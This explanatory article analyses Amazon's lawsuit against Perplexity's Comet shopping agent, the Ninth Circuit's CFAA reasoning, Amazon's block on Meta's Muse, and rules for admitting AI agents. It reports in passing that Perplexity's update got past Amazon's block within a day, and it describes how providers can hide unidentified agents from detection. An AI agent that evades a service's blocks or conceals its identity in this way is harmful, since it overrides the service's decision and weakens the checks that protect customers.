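Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. On 31 October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it keep the assistant out of Amazon's store (Amazon, 2025). The letter also described an earlier dispute over Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Amazon said this arrangement risked making returns difficult for customers, and that Perplexity had then agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

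Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet assistant in its store in early August 2025. It put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, a company must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

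On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, Chesney treated the customer's permission and Amazon's authorization as separate requirements, and Perplexity had only the customer's permission. The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision about a company that used Facebook members' passwords with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. A company that continues after receiving a letter telling it to stop is then breaking the law.

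Perplexity objected that any platform could use this rule to block outside agents, whatever its users wanted. The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the appeals court said the user accessed Amazon

"Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia. He suggested one in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to enter Amazon's computers. On 4 August the three judges set aside the injunction, rejecting the idea that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers.

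Their reasoning began with the route the messages took. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks for a kettle, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as where to click, for the browser to carry out. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out these steps and the court's conclusion that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". It's a bit like someone in a shop describing the shelves over the phone to a friend, who may choose everything without entering the shop.

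The court then asked whether Perplexity had gained access through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or a company. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was using it. *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case for the same reason. Power's own systems had sent messages on Facebook without passing them through a user's computer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

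The judges also worried that if Perplexity's access violated the CFAA, the customers who allowed it might be committing a crime too. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

This reasoning clearly answers who connected to Amazon but gives less weight to who made the decisions. Perplexity's servers work out each click, and the user may not be watching. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users. At some undefined point, a provider would do so much that a court would hold it responsible instead of the user. Goldman warns that this could make rulings inconsistent and expensive to fight.

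Amazon also failed to show that it would suffer lasting harm without the injunction. It had argued that the assistant might not find the best price or product. According to Cooley, the court found that argument weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Amazon can bring better evidence as the case goes on, so the court has not found that agents like Comet are safe.

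The judges ruled that, on the evidence so far, Amazon will probably lose under two anti-hacking laws. They said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open claims under contract and tort law.

### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of powerful agents. The Ninth Circuit denied the request on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

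The accusation could matter because the ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. The judges took the clearest description from a brief supporting Perplexity, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. They found that it matched both companies' accounts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. If evidence showed that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, Amazon could argue that the ruling no longer fitted the facts.

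### Agents that run in the provider's cloud

Muse works on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Each of OpenAI's dots also has its own cloud computer. When one of these agents opens a shop's page, the request comes from a machine that Meta or OpenAI runs rather than from the customer's own device.

The Ninth Circuit's main reason for siding with Perplexity therefore doesn't apply to Muse or Dots. Cooley warns that the legal risk is greater for agents that don't send their messages through the user's computer, and may be greater for agents that act more independently. Dots may fall into the second group too, since they can work overnight while their users sleep. *Power Ventures* also looks like a closer match for Muse and Dots, especially once a shop has told the provider to stop.

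Meta and OpenAI could still reasonably argue that they only lend the user a computer, and that the user decides what it does. Goldman mentions *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a company that let customers record television programmes on its own remote equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. The Ninth Circuit's concern about turning ordinary users into criminals would apply as well. A shop would have a better chance against Muse than Amazon had against Comet, but it could easily lose.

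It would be odd if a service's right to shut out an agent depended on where the agent runs, since the customer gives the same instruction and gets the same product either way. A rule that favored agents in the customer's browser could also reward the less safe design, because such an agent can reach the email and bank accounts open there, while an agent on a separate cloud computer can reach only what the customer has connected to it.

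### What a shop can do with its terms

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". The simplest way to enforce such terms is to close the account of a customer who breaks them. A customer could then lose a gift-card balance or the record they need for a warranty claim because an agent made a single purchase, so most people would give up the agent rather than risk their account.

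Customers probably aren't liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, even though the court said that they are the ones who access Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't exceed their authorized access by using it for a forbidden purpose. Ropes & Gray describes this as part of a trend towards a narrower reading of the CFAA. A customer who uses a forbidden tool to look at their own orders seems closer to that case than to a break-in, although no court appears to have decided the point.

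A service will find it harder to enforce its terms against the agent provider, which may never have agreed to them. But defeating a hacking claim may not protect the provider. hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. hiQ had used fake profiles, which put it in a worse position than an agent working in a real customer's account. Still, the accounts that Perplexity once managed might help Amazon argue that Perplexity had accepted Amazon's terms.

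A shop can also claim that the provider encouraged customers to break their contracts or interfered with the shop's computers. Goldman points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several grounds against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The comparison is limited because the brokers were taking seats from fans, while a shop normally wants to sell as much as it can.

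### How Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, without waiting for a court ruling, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. On the evening of 20 September 2026, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026) first reported the message in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

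Amazon gave several reasons, which Constantin collected. Meta hadn't told Amazon that Muse would visit the store, and Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, that it copied account data, and that agents bypass the personalized parts of Amazon's pages. A spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

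Meta didn't respond to several news outlets' requests for comment on the block. At launch, it had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". That statement and Amazon's could both be true, although TechSpot sees a partial contradiction between them. Meta was describing what the AI model can see, while Amazon was objecting to what Meta stores. Even if the model can't read a password, Meta still stores it, and a thief who broke into that storage might find many other people's passwords.

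Amazon could largely solve that problem itself by issuing access tokens that let Muse search and order but not change the password or delivery address. Muse could also identify itself. The complaint about personalized pages isn't about security. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, so it has a reason to want people to see those pages.

The comparison with food delivery is only partly convincing. A delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to its own customers and often handles their complaints. Muse goes to Amazon for someone who already has an Amazon account, so it is more like a personal shopper carrying the customer's loyalty card. A shop may be free to turn a personal shopper away, but it would have a harder time claiming that it never agreed to serve the customer.

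TechSpot adds that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well. If it succeeds, customers will lose independent agents at the largest American online shop, which is a broader problem than one company's carelessness.

### How a service recognizes an agent

An agent is easiest to block when it identifies itself. Browsers send a user-agent string, a short piece of text that names the software, with each request. A shop can set its server to refuse requests that name a particular agent, or to keep that agent out of the checkout. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have identified its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray. Anyone can copy such a string, so the signed requests that OpenAI and the card networks now use are better proof of who sent an agent.

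Without a label or a signature, the shop has to guess whether a visitor is an agent. It can look for unusual clicking patterns, or for visits from the internet addresses of data centres. Muse and Dots are easier to detect this way than Comet, whose requests come from the customer's home. A provider can hide by spreading its requests over many addresses, as RMG did when its customers bought tickets.

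Guessing which visitors are agents also shuts out people. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day from people and 10,000 from agents. If its software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it blocks 9,000 visits by agents and 10,000 by people. If agents identified themselves honestly, the shop would not block those people by mistake. It could also set a lower spending limit for agents or suspend a single provider's agents during an attack.

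But a shop can also use the signature that helps it protect its customers to shut out a competitor. A provider that signs every request is the easiest to exclude, while a dishonest one may get through. Perplexity made the security problem worse by refusing to identify its assistant, but a company would have an understandable reason to refuse if Amazon had already said it would block any agent it could identify.

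A fairer rule would require the provider to identify its agent and, in return, let the service refuse the agent only for a stated security reason, such as a recent attack or a missing approval step. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses only the identification part of this problem. The verification standards it calls for would help a shop confirm that a real customer had sent the agent, but they wouldn't by themselves require the shop to serve it.

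### Letting agents in by agreement

Some services admit agents on the service's own terms, as with retailers' apps inside ChatGPT, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Robinhood's agent accounts. Dedicated interfaces like these are usually safer than a shared password, because the service knows which agent is connecting and can limit what it does.

The service also decides what the interface leaves out. A gym could let agents sign people up but not cancel their memberships. A shop could supply its own prices but forbid the agent to show them beside a rival's. An agent using the ordinary website wouldn't face those limits.

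Agreements also favour large providers. OpenAI can negotiate with Walmart, but a new company with 5,000 users can't negotiate with thousands of shops. Registration with Visa or Mastercard could help if shops agreed to admit every registered agent, though the networks would then have a lot of power over who could register.

United's November ban on "unauthorized" agents leaves room for such agreements. Because the ban also covers travel agencies, a passenger can't avoid it by sending the agent to another site. The airline's concern about shared passwords is a good reason to offer limited access tokens, and its concern about unintended changes is a good reason to ask the passenger before making any. If United approves some agents but not others, the reasons it gives will show more about its motives than the ban does.

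### When the law requires a service to open up

European banks have less freedom to refuse than American shops. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the matching British rules, a bank must let a licensed company start payments from a customer's online account if the customer agrees. The company must identify itself to the bank but doesn't need a contract with it. The bank can refuse access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized use, so it would struggle to justify applying a blanket ban on outside transactions, like Citi's, to such a company. An agent provider would need a licence or a licensed partner, and the customer would still have to approve most payments.

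In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives bank customers a right to their account information in electronic form. The Act's definition of a consumer includes an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting on a consumer's behalf, though Congress wrote it in 2010 and presumably had people in mind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules in 2024, but in October 2025 a federal court stopped the Bureau from enforcing them while the Bureau reconsidered them. Even a broad reading of section 1033 would mainly help agents that read account information, not agents that move money.

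The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly requires Amazon to give customers, and companies they choose, continuous access to the data those customers have generated on its marketplace. An agent could use this right to read past orders and notice that a customer buys coffee filters every two months, but not to place the next order.

American competition law offers Meta less help. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist is free to choose whom it deals with, apart from narrow exceptions. Meta would have to show that Amazon has monopoly power and that blocking Muse harms competition, not just Meta. Amazon's use of its own buying tool while blocking rivals' agents would be useful evidence, but probably not enough for Meta to win.

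These laws distinguish between reading an account and acting on it, but for customers it may matter more whether they can go elsewhere. If an agent can't buy a kettle on Amazon, the customer can easily buy one from another shop. But a customer with a United ticket can't ask Delta to change it, and only the company that sold a subscription can cancel it. Customers therefore have a stronger claim to use an agent to deal with something they already own or owe than to buy something new. The service could still fairly require the agent to identify itself and the customer to confirm anything hard to undo.
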